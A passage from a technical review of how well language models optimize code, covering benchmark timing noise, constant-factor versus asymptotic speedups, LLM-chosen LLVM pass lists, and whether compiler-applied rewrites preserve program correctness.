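The limit applies when start-up time stays the same, but a rewrite can shorten start-up, for instance by loading fewer libraries. If start-up in the first row fell from 1 millisecond to 0.5, the measured speedup would be 1.96× with no change to the actual work. Liu and colleagues count such savings in their scores. These savings are useful to someone who runs a short program thousands of times, but they hardly matter on an input that takes a minute.

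Small test inputs can also hide real improvements. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks of short Python functions, each of which comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Two of the benchmarks, EffiBench and Mercury, time each program only once. They ran both solutions to all 1,538 tasks 30 times each, and a statistical test found the supposedly faster one significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11%. At their threshold, the test can wrongly accept up to 5% of pairs with no real difference, which would be about 77 tasks here. But 92 of the 94 differences were large, and chance alone seldom produces large differences.

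Le and colleagues then compared the code by hand in 308 of the tasks without a significant difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the ordinary one. The other 209 had changes that should have helped, but the benefit didn't show up in the tests. For example, one task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, which takes O(n³) steps, while the faster one takes only O(n²). But the longest list in the tests has six numbers, which form only 20 groups of three.

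Language models wrote more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks where the original tests had found no difference in speed. The new tests showed a significant gain in about a quarter of these tasks, but the supposed improvements in the rest remained undetected.

The tests for programming contests have a similar weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the original tests in their contest data took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few tens of milliseconds could decide which program seemed faster. When they reran unchanged code on the computers that were also training their model, the code's rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points. They switched to separate machines for timing.

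*FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark built from large software projects, removes tasks where even a good optimization would make no measurable difference. It repeatedly times the original code and an expert's improved version, and keeps a task only if the expert's version is significantly faster on at least one of the task's workloads. This filter can't ensure that the timing of a model's own rewrite is reliable.

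### Comparing one model with another

Averages over many programs are steadier than single readings. *EffiBench-X* (2025) ran the programs written by one model, DeepSeek-R1, three times, and the model's overall score for running time stayed between 61.33% and 63.55%. But a steady average can still be biased. PIE's control, which timed 500 pairs of identical programs, gave a mean speedup of about 1.12×, although the true value was 1×. The standard deviation was 0.36, so the standard error of the mean was only 0.016, and repeating the control under the same conditions would probably give about 1.12× again.

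Models also add variation of their own, because they write a different program on each attempt. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on kernels, small routines that do the heavy computation in scientific software. Its authors ran the same agents repeatedly and calculated how large a difference between two setups must be before a comparison can reliably detect it. For n kernels, the smallest detectable ratio of speeds is

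exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between repeated attempts. The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. One model had a σ of 0.41 and another 1.09. With 40 kernels, the smallest detectable ratio is therefore 1.3× for the first and 2.0× for the second. By the same formula, detecting a 1.1× difference would take about 290 kernels for the first model and about 2,050 for the second.

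## Do the speedups come from better algorithms?

Only some of them do. A program can become faster because it uses an algorithm that needs fewer steps, or because it takes the same steps more cheaply. The difference appears when the input grows. Suppose the old program takes an² nanoseconds on an input of size n. If the new program takes bn², the speedup is a/b at every size, which is a constant-factor gain. If it takes bn, the speedup is

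an² / bn = (a/b) × n,

which keeps rising as the input gets larger. This is an asymptotic gain. With a = 1 and b = 50, the new program is five times slower than the old one at n = 10, equally fast at n = 50, and 20,000 times faster at n = 1,000,000. A speedup measured at one size therefore doesn't reveal which sort of gain produced it.

### What 120 edits changed

For PIE, Shypula and colleagues took a random sample of 120 edits by their best model, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned with synthetic pairs, and sorted the changes by hand into four categories.

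| Category | Share | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34.15% | Storing results that a recursive function would recompute; using a formula |
| Input/output | 26.02% | Replacing `cin` and `cout` with `scanf` and `printf` |
| Data structures | 21.14% | Replacing vectors, which can grow, with plain arrays |
| Miscellaneous | 18.70% | Dropping needless initialization; replacing costly function calls with constants |

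These percentages match counts of 42, 32, 26 and 23 out of 123, not 120, so a few edits probably received two labels.

The categories only roughly separate asymptotic gains from constant-factor ones. "Algorithm" includes removing redundant checks and manipulating individual bits, which usually save a constant factor. "Data structures" includes some switches to hash maps, which can replace a search through a whole list with a single lookup. The shares also count edits rather than time saved, so better algorithms may have produced most of the model's speedup, not just a third of it.

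Three of the five example edits that the team prints fit neither definition well. In one, the slow program computes the factorials of all numbers up to 100,004 to print just one of them, while the new program computes only as far as it needs to. This saves nearly all the multiplications when the input n is 10 and almost none when n is 100,000, so the speedup shrinks as the input grows. In another, the slow program counts through two million numbers to find one it has already read. In the third, it tries a million pairs of numbers where a much shorter search would do. Removing this waste does improve the programs, but small tests make the improvement look especially large.

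### Sorting, scanning and `scanf`

Another printed edit does contain an asymptotic gain. The program reads m ranges and counts the whole numbers that lie in all of them. For the ranges 1–8, 3–10 and 2–6, the answer is four, because only 3, 4, 5 and 6 qualify. The answer depends only on the largest lower end (3) and the smallest upper end (6).

The slow program stores the lower ends of the ranges in one list and the upper ends in another, then sorts both to find the largest lower end and the smallest upper end. Sorting m numbers takes on the order of m log m steps. The model's version keeps only the largest lower end and the smallest upper end so far and updates them as it reads each range, so it takes on the order of m steps for m ranges.

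The same edit also replaces `cin`, the C++ input stream, with C's `scanf`. By default, C++ keeps its streams synchronized with C's input functions so that a program can use both, which slows reads through `cin`. With `scanf`, the program still reads the same 2m numbers but reads each one faster.

The edit makes both changes at once, so we can't tell from its speedup how much each contributed. The table estimates this by assuming each number takes 100 nanoseconds to read with `cin`, 40 to read with `scanf`, 3 × log₂ m to sort, and 1 to compare with the current largest or smallest. The estimate ignores the program's start-up time.

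| Ranges (m) | One pass, still `cin` | `scanf`, still sorting | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09× | 2.20× | 2.68× |
| 1,000 | 1.29× | 1.86× | 3.17× |
| 100,000 | 1.48× | 1.67× | 3.65× |
| 1,000,000 | 1.58× | 1.60× | 3.90× |

The gain from the better algorithm grows with m, as expected, but at a million ranges it only just matches the gain from `scanf`. Sorting takes only a factor of log m longer than a single pass, and both versions must still read all the input. Replacing an n² algorithm with a linear one would give a much larger gain.

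### Smaller arrays

The ten speedups that Shypula and colleagues flagged as doubtful came from declaring smaller arrays.

Contest programs often reserve an array big enough for the largest input the problem allows. Memory that a program never touches adds almost no running time, because the operating system supplies it only on first use. But many programs fill the whole array with zeros or loop over all of it. An array of 1,000,000 four-byte integers takes up 4 MB, or nearly 1,000 of the 4,096-byte pages in which operating systems usually supply memory. An array of 1,000 integers needs about one page and also fits in the processor's fastest cache.

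Suppose the task is to print up to 1,000,000 numbers in reverse order. The old program sets all 1,000,000 entries of an array to zero, reads the numbers into it, and prints them backwards. A model changes only the array's size, to 1,000. On tests with 10, 100 or 1,000 numbers, the two programs print the same output. If clearing the large array took a millisecond and starting the program took another, the speedup on the smallest tests would be nearly 2×.

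With 1,001 numbers, the new program writes one entry past the end of its array. C++ doesn't check for this and leaves the result undefined, so the program might print the right answer. With 1,000,000 numbers, which the problem allows, the writes would run almost 4 MB past the end, and the program will almost certainly crash.

The same edit would be safe if the problem's inputs never contained more than 1,000 numbers. A contestant knows the limit from the problem statement, but PIE's prompts contain only the slow program. Some of the human pairs the model trained on presumably shrink arrays correctly, and the model can imitate that edit without knowing the limit that made it safe. Shypula and colleagues don't report how many of the ten edits would fail on an input the problem allows.

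Long inputs would catch the fault, but PIE's two-minute limit on each simulation may have removed some of them. Reading a million numbers at 100 nanoseconds each takes a tenth of a second on a real processor. A simulator that runs 5,000 times slower would need more than eight minutes, so PIE would drop that test. At that rate, the simulator could read about 240,000 numbers in two minutes. A test with 100,000 numbers would remain and expose the array of 1,000 entries, but a program with an array of 300,000 entries would pass every remaining test even though the array is still too small. The team removed only a small set of tests, so a shortage of long inputs in the original suite may have mattered more.

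### How one large gain dominates an average

Suppose a model speeds up nine programs by 1.2× and a tenth by 50×. The mean speedup is

(9 × 1.2 + 50) / 10 = 6.08×,

although no program got anywhere near 6× faster. The median is 1.2× and the geometric mean is 1.74×. If each program originally took one second, the whole set now takes 7.52 seconds instead of ten, a speedup of 1.33×. A reader who sees only the 6.08× might conclude that the model usually finds much better algorithms, when it did so once.

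The mean speedup can even make each of two models look faster than the other. In *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) imagine a model A whose code takes twice as long as model B's on 99 tasks but is 100 times faster on one. The mean speedup of A over B is 1.495×, and that of B over A is 1.98×.

PIE also reports the share of programs that became at least 10% faster. With eight attempts, GPT-4 with retrieval reached this mark on 76% of the programs, and the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama with performance tags reached it on 67%. CodeLlama still had the higher mean speedup, 5.65× against 3.93×. If all the other programs count as 1×, the improved ones averaged about 8× for CodeLlama and 4.9× for GPT-4. But the 10% mark counts a 1.2× speedup the same as a 50× one, so we would need the median, or preferably the full distribution, to see how many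 gains were large.

### Should input/output gains count?

Replacing `cin` with `scanf` makes a program run faster without changing its output, which is what a user wants from an optimizer. GCC doesn't make this change, even at `-O3`. In a program that reads 100,000 numbers and adds them up, reading them takes most of the time, and no better algorithm would help as much.

However, the same substitution works in nearly every contest program, so a short script could make it. A single line that turns off the synchronization, `ios::sync_with_stdio(false)`, often brings much of the benefit. A model that had learned nothing else would still score above 1× on PIE. Most software outside programming contests spends little of its time reading numbers as text, so the trick wouldn't speed it up much.

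Input/output gains are therefore legitimate speedups but weak evidence of skill at optimization. To measure that skill separately, researchers could run such a script on all the slow programs first and count only any further speedup from the model.

### Benchmarks with larger inputs

Liu and colleagues' two-model example comes from the paper that introduced EvalPerf, a 2024 benchmark. For each task, a language model writes a generator for inputs of adjustable size. The size doubles until some correct solution runs out of time (20 seconds) or memory (16 GB). The inputs also have to be demanding. A primality test that tries possible divisors stops immediately on an even number, however large, so its generator has to produce large primes. With the new inputs, 121 tasks separated correct solutions into at least four levels of speed, compared with 25 using an earlier benchmark's tests. On these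 121 tasks, asking the models of the time for fast code didn't reliably make their code more efficient, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones in the same family.

Mercury, also from 2024, scores each correct program by how its running time ranks among human solutions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality, notes a clear gap between these scores and Mercury's ordinary pass rates. But a ranking by time doesn't show why one program is faster. In Le and colleagues' retest of four benchmarks, Mercury's supposedly faster solutions were significantly faster in only 11 of 256 tasks, and EvalPerf's in 16 of 118, the highest rate of the four.

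Le and colleagues' more demanding tests revealed more speedups from newer models. On the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote significantly faster code than the ordinary solution in 150 of 1,538 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80. On the larger tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1, the counts rose to 680 and 274. The original inputs were too small to show most of Claude's improvements or much of the difference between the two models.

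Larger inputs alone do not separate asymptotic gains from constant-factor ones, because they make both easier to measure. One of Le and colleagues' examples finds the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character. The ordinary solution moves the start of the stretch forward one character at a time, and the faster one jumps straight to the right place. Their speeds did not differ significantly on the original tests, which used strings of at most 10 characters, but did on strings of a million characters. Both solutions take time proportional to the length of the string, so the gain is a constant factor.

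### Benchmarks that label complexity

Separating the two requires timings at several sizes. Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, run each Python program on inputs of increasing size and fit its running times to curves of the form

time ≈ c × f(n),

where f(n) might be n, n log n or n². The best-fitting f, with some preference for simple ones, gives the program's complexity class, and c measures its constant factor within that class.

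Linear and quadratic programs are easy to tell apart because doubling the input doubles the time of a linear program and quadruples that of a quadratic one. An n log n program is harder to tell from a linear one. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 items multiplies its time by 2.2, so a 10% timing error could make it look linear. In a sample of 125 programs, the time complexity labels agreed with a human reviewer's for 84%.

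Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, one of the stronger models in the test, solved 70.0% of the problems when any correct program counted. The rate fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked for the best complexity class and the program had to achieve it. In a separate task, the researchers asked for the fastest possible code within a given class and compared the constant c of the best of 20 attempts with that of human solutions. Qwen3's constant was lower than that of about 80% of human solutions in the same class, though this figure covers only problems on which all the leading models succeeded. The model seems to have been better at writing efficient code within a class than at reaching the best class.

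The models also had trouble writing slower programs on purpose. Qwen3 produced a correct program for every complexity class of a problem only 6.5% of the time, although adding a useless sort is enough to turn a linear program into an n log n one. The researchers suspect that models recall well-known efficient solutions and don't really reason about complexity. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are probably out of date.

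In their 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, Chambon and colleagues combined larger inputs with complexity labels. They had language models write generators for demanding inputs and kept only tests on which human solutions produced the same output. The running times of correct human solutions varied enough to rank programs by speed in at most 3.8% of problems with the original contest tests, compared with 48.2% with the new ones.

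They then trained CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write fast solutions. In up to 83% of comparisons on a separate set of problems, it produced faster code than a version trained only for correctness. But it improved the complexity class only 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the fastest correct human submissions. Much of its speed advantage therefore probably came from constant factors.

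## How can a model optimize code by choosing compiler passes?

A model can optimize a program by choosing which compiler passes to run and in what order, instead of writing new source code, which can break the program. The model outputs a short list, such as `-reg2mem -simplifycfg -mem2reg`, and the LLVM compiler toolkit makes the changes. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes this as using the model as a "selector" and lists safety as its main advantage, because the model can only pick from transformations that compiler engineers wrote. However, LLVM has bugs, and an unusual order of passes can expose them.

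### Why order matters, and what a search costs

One pass often prepares the code for another. Clang's unoptimized IR keeps each variable in memory and reloads it at every use, which hides a lot of waste from later passes. The pass `mem2reg` moves these values into registers. A pass that deletes redundant calculations may delete far more of them if it runs after `mem2reg`. In *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2023), a list that lacked `mem2reg` left one function with ten instructions instead of seven.

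LLVM's -Oz setting, which optimizes for small program size, runs the same list of passes on every program. A list chosen for one program can do better, but finding it requires a search. Cummins and colleagues used LLVM 10, which gave them 122 passes, and lists of up to nine passes allow roughly 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. Trying them all at one compilation per millisecond would take about 30 million years.

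An autotuner searches a small part of this space by compiling the program many times with different lists of passes and keeping the best result. Cummins and colleagues' autotuner tried random lists on each function for 13 minutes, then removed any pass from the best list that didn't affect the result. It also tried each function's best list on all the other functions. For a million training functions, this took 9,016 CPU days and improved instruction count by 5.8% over -Oz. Few programmers would wait 13 minutes per function for that improvement, so the researchers trained a model to predict the list the autotuner would find.

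### Meta's 2023 model

The model has 7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, but the team trained it from scratch on the million functions. Each prompt contains the unoptimized IR of one function. Each answer in the training data contains the autotuner's pass list, the instruction counts before and after optimization, and the optimized code. In use, the model writes only the pass list, and the compiler applies the passes.

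Cummins and colleagues tested their model on 100,000 new functions against the autotuner and two earlier machine-learning methods, AutoPhase and Coreset-NVP. AutoPhase is a reinforcement learning agent that chooses passes from 56 statistics about the code. Coreset-NVP predicts which pass list from a fixed set of good ones will work best.

| Method | Extra compilations | Functions improved | Functions made worse | Improvement over -Oz |
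|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autotuner | 2,522,253,069 | 6,764 | 0 | 5.03% |
| 2023 model | 0 | 4,136 | 526 | 3.01% |
| Coreset-NVP | 442,747 | 3,985 | 6,072 | −1.88% |
| AutoPhase | 4,500,000 | 1,558 | 8,400 | −3.85% |

The percentages appear to come from dividing the -Oz instruction count by the new one. The model removed a net 18,840 of the 645,773 instructions that -Oz left, or 2.9%, while the autotuner removed 4.8%. The model got about 60% of the autotuner's gain. It needed no extra compilations, but writing a pass list took about a hundred times as long as compiling with it.

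For 93.2% of the functions, the autotuner found nothing better than plain -Oz, and the model chose -Oz 94.3% of the time. The functions averaged only six or seven instructions after -Oz, partly because the model could handle only about 2,000 tokens at once, including its own answer. Larger functions had more room for improvement, so the results might understate what the method could do on ordinary software.

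In 710 cases, the model's list of compiler passes beat the autotuner's. For one function of 39 instructions, the autotuner tried 26,000 orderings and got it down to 14 instructions, while the model's list got it down to 13. That list occurs five times in the training data, so the model had presumably learned what kind of function it suits.

#### Keeping -Oz as a backup

Whenever the model suggests something other than -Oz, the user can compile the function with both and keep the smaller result. This eliminated the 526 cases that got worse and raised the model's improvement from 3.01% to 3.52%, but it required 5,721 extra compilations.

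The backup works like fallback to baseline. Instruction counts don't vary as timings do, so the version with the lower count is reliably the smaller one. But the backup also makes weak methods look much better. It raised AutoPhase from −3.85% to 1.02% and Coreset-NVP from −1.88% to 2.55%, although neither method had found any additional improvements.

Because the count is exact, it is also safe to sample many lists and keep the best. *Priority Sampling of Large Language Models for Compilers* (2024) introduced a way to draw lists from a model, starting with the most probable and never repeating one. With 30 samples, a model trained on the same kind of task raised its improvement over -Oz from 2.87% to 5% and outperformed the autotuner that had produced its training answers.

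#### Why train the model to write code it won't use?

Training the model to write the optimized code as well as a pass list improved its choice of passes, even though writing the code is the harder task and could have interfered with learning to choose passes. Cummins and colleagues tested this by training another copy without the code-writing target. On 1,000 validation functions, that copy improved on -Oz by 4.15%, compared with 4.95% for the full model, so dropping the target lost 16% of the gain. Halving the training data lost 21% of it.

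The researchers believe that writing the code forces the model to learn what the passes do. That seems plausible, but the longer answers also gave the model much more text per function to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. The model's code was too unreliable to replace the compiler's, since about one output in ten didn't compile.

### LLM Compiler

In *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) scaled up the method and released the models for others to build on. They started from Code Llama, whose training data included plenty of source code but very little IR or assembly, and trained versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters in four stages.

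| Stage | Tokens | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| IR and assembly | 401 billion | The next token of compiler-generated code |
| Compiler emulation | 145 billion | The code and its size after a random list of passes |
| Choosing passes | 84 billion | The best known pass list, plus the sizes and the optimized code |
| Disassembly | 80 billion | The IR that corresponds to a piece of assembly |

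The first two stages, 546 billion tokens in all, produced the general model, LLM Compiler. The last two produced LLM Compiler FTD, a fine-tuned version that chooses passes. Each later stage mixed in about 15% of earlier data to preserve what the model had learned.

#### Finding pass lists to imitate

The training answers again came from an autotuner, this time run on 4.5 million pieces of IR with 167 passes from LLVM 17. It measured the size of the binary's code and stored data instead of counting IR instructions. For each program, it tried an average of about 4,900 random lists of up to 50 passes each and kept the list that gave the smallest binary.

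A random list of 50 passes contains many that have no effect, so the team removed these and sorted the rest into a standard order wherever reordering didn't change the result. They then tried inserting each of the 167 passes at every position. The final lists averaged 3.84 passes. This cleaning matters for a model that learns by imitation, because training penalizes any departure from the given answer, even a different list that would produce an identical program.

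After discarding lists that broke test programs, the team took the 100 pass lists that had most often come out best and tried them on every program. This improved some results and cut the number of different best lists from about 1.5 million to 581,000, so the model had fewer answers to learn. The whole search took 28 billion compilations and more than 21,000 CPU days, and produced binaries 7.1% smaller than -Oz did.

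#### Results on MiBench

The main test used MiBench, a suite of 24 programs typical of embedded devices. Cummins and colleagues split files that were too long for the model into separate functions. About 18% of the resulting pieces were still too long, so they used -Oz for those and included them in the averages.

The 13-billion-parameter model's binaries were 4.88% smaller than those from -Oz, or 5.26% smaller when the team compiled each file with both the model's passes and -Oz and kept the smaller result. The model made 61% of the files smaller and 12% larger. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 4.77% and 5.24%. GPT-4 Turbo, without special training, made only 13 of 2,398 files smaller and 24 larger.

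A separate experiment compared the 7-billion-parameter model with the autotuner on 500 programs similar to those in the training data. The model averaged a 5.12% improvement and the autotuner 6.63%, so the model achieved 77% of the autotuner's gain. That share may not apply to MiBench, whose programs came from elsewhere.

The same experiment suggests that the 546 billion tokens of general compiler training helped little with choosing passes. The original Code Llama, trained only to choose passes, reached 4.94%. Adding both general stages raised this to 5.15%, and adding the disassembly stage lowered it to 5.12%. A model trained from scratch on the pass lists alone reached 4.79%. The general training made a much larger difference to disassembly.

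### Smaller programs aren't always faster

Both of Meta's models learned by imitating pass lists that an autotuner had selected for code size alone, so any effect on running time was incidental. Cummins and colleagues said in both papers that they intended to target running time later, and that code size made the training data simpler to collect.

Making code smaller can conflict with making it faster. Suppose a loop runs 1,000 times, and each round takes four instructions of useful work and two more to count the round and jump back. The loop is six instructions long, and the processor executes 6,000. A compiler can unroll the loop by copying the useful work four times, so that it is 18 instructions long but runs only 250 times. The processor then executes 4,500 instructions. The unrolled code is probably faster, but an autotuner for size would reject it because it is three times as long.

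Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AwareCompiler*, counted IR instructions in seven benchmark suites. LLVM's -Oz setting removed an average of 29.98% of the instructions in unoptimized code, while -O3, the setting meant for speed, removed 12.74%. On one suite, OpenCV, -O3 increased the count by 8.90%.

Optimizing for running time would require programs that the autotuner can run. A compiler can measure the size of any function, but timing it requires input data and a program that calls it, and Cummins and colleagues didn't have these for all of their 2023 test functions. The search would also take much longer. If each of the 28 billion compilations for LLM Compiler required 13 runs of a tenth of a second (three warm-ups and ten timings, as with SuperCoder), the timing alone would take about 420,000 CPU days, or 20 times the CPU time of the original search.

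Timing noise would also affect the training answers, since the fastest of 4,900 timed pass lists might just have had a lucky measurement. The autotuner could no longer reliably remove redundant passes, because a pass that saves half a percent would be hard to distinguish from one that does nothing. The best list can also differ between processors, so data collected on one machine might lead to poor choices on another.

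### Reinforcement learning for pass lists

A model can learn to choose passes through reinforcement learning, in which it proposes its own pass lists and the compiler scores them. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *Compiler-R1* that they were the first to train a language model this way. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 800 examples to teach it the procedure, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 19,000 programs.

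Compiler-R1 is given 56 statistics about the program instead of its code. These are the same statistics that AutoPhase uses, such as the numbers of branches and memory instructions. In a side experiment, models given only these statistics chose passes about as well as models given the full IR, which suggests that the extra detail in the IR didn't help much.

The model first proposes a list and calls a tool that compares it with -Oz. If the list is no better, the model can call a second tool, which searches for a better one. If that fails too, it should answer -Oz. The reward has two parts, one for following this procedure and one for

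(instructions in the unoptimized program − instructions after the chosen passes) / instructions in the unoptimized program.

Pan and colleagues measured the reduction from the unoptimized program because it gives a denser and more consistent signal than a comparison with -Oz. Almost any sensible list of passes gets some reward. But the model gets little extra for beating -Oz, the compiler's standard setting. If a program has 1,000 instructions, and -Oz reduces it to 500 and the best list to 480, -Oz scores 0.50 and the best list 0.52.

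The 7-billion-parameter version of Compiler-R1 cut instructions by an average of 8.46% relative to -Oz on seven benchmark suites. The cut was 22.44% on one suite of scientific programs and averaged 6.1% on the other six. OpenTuner, a conventional autotuner, averaged a 6.09% cut and took 200 seconds per program, compared with 26 seconds for Compiler-R1. A model of the same size that had only learned to imitate good lists of passes produced 14.78% more instructions than -Oz with one attempt and 4.66% fewer with the best of 40.

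It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the model itself, because it could call the search tool. The 3-billion-parameter version sometimes skipped the required check of its own list and went straight to the search. It followed the full procedure in fewer than half of its test runs, yet it averaged a 5.12% improvement, compared with 3.87% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which followed the procedure more often. The main comparison doesn't include the search tool running by itself, which would help show how much the model adds.

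AwareCompiler gives some reason to think the search was important. Several of the same researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with the same family of models, benchmark suites and passes, but it consults a knowledge base of passes and past results instead of using a search tool. Its best version removed 30.03% of the unoptimized instructions, compared with 29.98% for plain -Oz, and the two larger versions did slightly worse than -Oz. Training still helped a great deal, since all ten models in the comparison that were not trained for this task removed fewer instructions than -Oz, including GPT-5 at 12.91% and Claude Opus 4 at 22.76%.

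### Choosing passes for speed

By 2026, researchers had begun to train models to choose passes for speed. In *ECCO*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on explanations, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, of why good pass lists worked. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing clock cycles relative to -O3. When the trained model is used, a genetic algorithm starts from the model's pass list, makes random changes and keeps the better versions. The model's choices also influence which passes the algorithm tries most often.

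The full system reduced cycles by 24.44%, compared with 23.70% for the best conventional search, so the model's guidance added little. On its own, the 7-billion-parameter model reduced cycles by 19.43% with the best of 32 attempts, but by only 5.04% with a single attempt.

The team estimated these cycles with llvm-mca, a tool that predicts how long a processor would take to execute a sequence of instructions without running the program. This makes the reward quick to compute and free of noise, but the tool doesn't model cache misses. By default, it also treats its input as one straight sequence, so it doesn't account for one loop running a million times and another only once. In the unrolling example, it would count 18 instructions instead of six and probably predict that the unrolled version is slower. If the team used it this way on whole programs, some of the 24.44% may come from undoing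 -O3's unrolling, which could make the programs slower when run.

*AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) timed real programs and found much smaller gains. It used agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2, without further training, to edit LLVM's -O3 pass list over three rounds, guided by the compiler's messages and the measured times. With a fallback to -O3 whenever the edited list made a program slower, the average speedup was 1.043× on an Intel desktop processor and 1.117× on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small ARM computer. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain on ARM to LLVM's more cautious default settings there.

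Both teams tested OpenTuner on cBench, a suite of general-purpose programs. ECCO estimated that it cut cycles by 31.68%, which would be a 1.46× speedup. Li and colleagues timed the programs on the Intel machine and measured a speedup of only 1.057×, even with 500 attempts per program. The teams used different versions of LLVM, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on estimated cycles as a measure of speed.

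A single choice of passes is unreliable. When the agents could not revert to -O3, their first attempt slowed down 13 of the 31 cBench programs on the Intel machine, and the average speedup was 1.010×. After three rounds, the average was 1.040×, but six programs were still slower than under -O3. OpenTuner averaged 0.991× with three attempts, so the agents are useful when compiling and timing each attempt takes a long time. A programmer who has time for 500 timed attempts would get slightly faster code from the ordinary search.

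## Are programs safe once the compiler does the rewriting?

Programs are usually safe when the compiler does the rewriting, but the standard argument for this has a weak step. The argument is that the model only chooses which compiler passes to run, and each pass preserves the program's meaning, so the optimized program means the same as the original. Cummins and colleagues relied on this argument in their 2023 paper, writing that "correctness is supplied by the compiler". On this view, a poor answer from the model can make a program larger but can't break it.

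A program isn't guaranteed to keep its meaning when the compiler does the rewriting, because some LLVM passes aren't designed to preserve meaning and others are but have bugs. If every pass did preserve the meaning of every valid program, any sequence of passes would too, in any order, because each pass would start from a correct program and produce another. It is easy to make sure that the model only names real passes, since LLVM stops with an error if a list contains an invented name.

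### Passes that change the program

LLVM 17's optimizer accepts 346 pass arguments, of which Cummins and colleagues used 167 for LLM Compiler. They left out utilities, such as a pass that draws a graph of which functions call which, and passes that deliberately change what a program does. One of the latter is `internalize`, which makes functions private to their file. Code in other files can then no longer call them, and later passes may delete those that the file doesn't use. This is fine when the compiler is given the whole program, but it breaks a file that belongs to a larger program. An autotuner looking for the smallest binary would have chosen `internalize` often, because deleting functions makes the binary smaller.

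Bugs are harder to exclude because nobody has a complete list of them. A month of testing LLVM with *FLUX*, a tool that randomly combines LLVM's own unit tests, found 28 bugs. Of these, 22 crashed the compiler, which a user would notice, but the other six made it silently produce incorrect code.

Unusual pass lists probably run into more of these bugs than ordinary settings. *CombCT* (2026) reports that most compiler bugs occur during optimization, especially under specific sequences of passes, and researchers have done little to test such sequences. Programmers nearly always use -O2, -O3 or another standard setting, so any serious bug there soon affects somebody, whereas a random list of passes may never have been run before.

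### Testing a list on other programs

Cummins and colleagues therefore built PassListEval, a tool for finding pass lists that break programs. It uses 164 short C++ programs from HumanEval-X, a collection of programming exercises that each come with a reference solution and unit tests. In one exercise, the program must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold.

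PassListEval applies the candidate list to all 164 solutions. It compiles the unit tests separately with a conservative -O2 setting, so that a faulty list can't damage them, then links the two parts and runs them. A program crashes if it fails any of its tests. If any program crashes or doesn't compile, PassListEval rejects the list.

It rejected 167,971 of the 1,704,443 different lists that the autotuner had found, or 9.85%. Each list had 164 chances to fail and was rejected if it failed once, so the figure doesn't mean that LLVM breaks one program in ten. It also combines compiler failures with faulty programs, and Cummins and colleagues don't give separate counts.

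The way the autotuner chose these lists may have raised the failure rate. For each training program, it picked the list that produced the smallest binary, and a list that wrongly deletes code produces a very small one. PassListEval tested the lists only after the autotuner had chosen them.

PassListEval's main limitation is that it tests the list on other programs, not on the one the user wants to optimize. Suppose a list breaks a fraction q of all programs. If the 164 exercises were a random sample of programs, the list would pass with probability

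(1 − q)<sup>164</sup>.

A list that breaks 10% of programs would almost never pass, but one that breaks 1% would pass 19% of the time, and one that breaks 0.1% would pass 85% of the time. The exercises also aren't a random sample. They are short and do ordinary things with numbers, lists and text, so they probably wouldn't reveal a bug that appears only in, say, an image decoder's low-level code.

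### Testing the program itself

In their MiBench evaluation, Cummins and colleagues also tested the programs they were optimizing. They first ran PassListEval on every list the model wrote and substituted -Oz for any list that failed. Then they linked the optimized files into complete programs and compared their outputs with those of the same programs compiled at a conservative -O2. This method, called differential testing, runs two versions of a program on the same input and treats any difference in output as a sign of a fault, so it does not require known correct answers.

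Differential testing checks the right program, but only on the inputs that the benchmark supplies. The outputs still agree if the passes break an error handler that none of those inputs triggers, or if -O2 and the model's list hit the same compiler bug. When the outputs differ, the test doesn't show which list caused the difference. Ghostscript, the program with the most source files in the suite, consisted of 1,052 pieces after the researchers split its files, and most of those pieces could have their own list. Finding a single bad list by switching half of the remaining lists back to -Oz each time would take about ten rebuilds.

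Cummins and colleagues don't report how many lists failed either test. The model's average size reduction of 4.88% counts each substituted -Oz as no improvement, so it doesn't show how often the model's own choice would have broken something.

This substitution serves a different purpose from the -Oz backup, which protects only against larger binaries. If a faulty list deletes necessary code, its binary may well be smaller, and the backup would keep it.

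### When the model writes the IR itself

The 2023 model had learned to write both pass lists and optimized IR, and Cummins and colleagues examined its output for all 100,000 test functions.

| Model-written IR | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 9.7% |
| Identical to the compiler's output | 68.4% |
| Compiled but differed from the compiler's output | 21.9% |

More than half of the 9,744 functions that didn't compile had type errors, such as defining a value as an integer and then using it as a yes-or-no condition. In another case, the model dropped one character while copying a 493-character string. The compiler caught this because IR includes the length of each string. If the model had swapped one character for another, the code would have compiled and printed the wrong text.

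Cummins and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 21.9% were correct, because they couldn't run all of the functions to compare the old and new versions. Many of the differences could be harmless, such as another variable name or a + b in place of b + a. The share of correct functions therefore lies between 68.4% and 90.3%.

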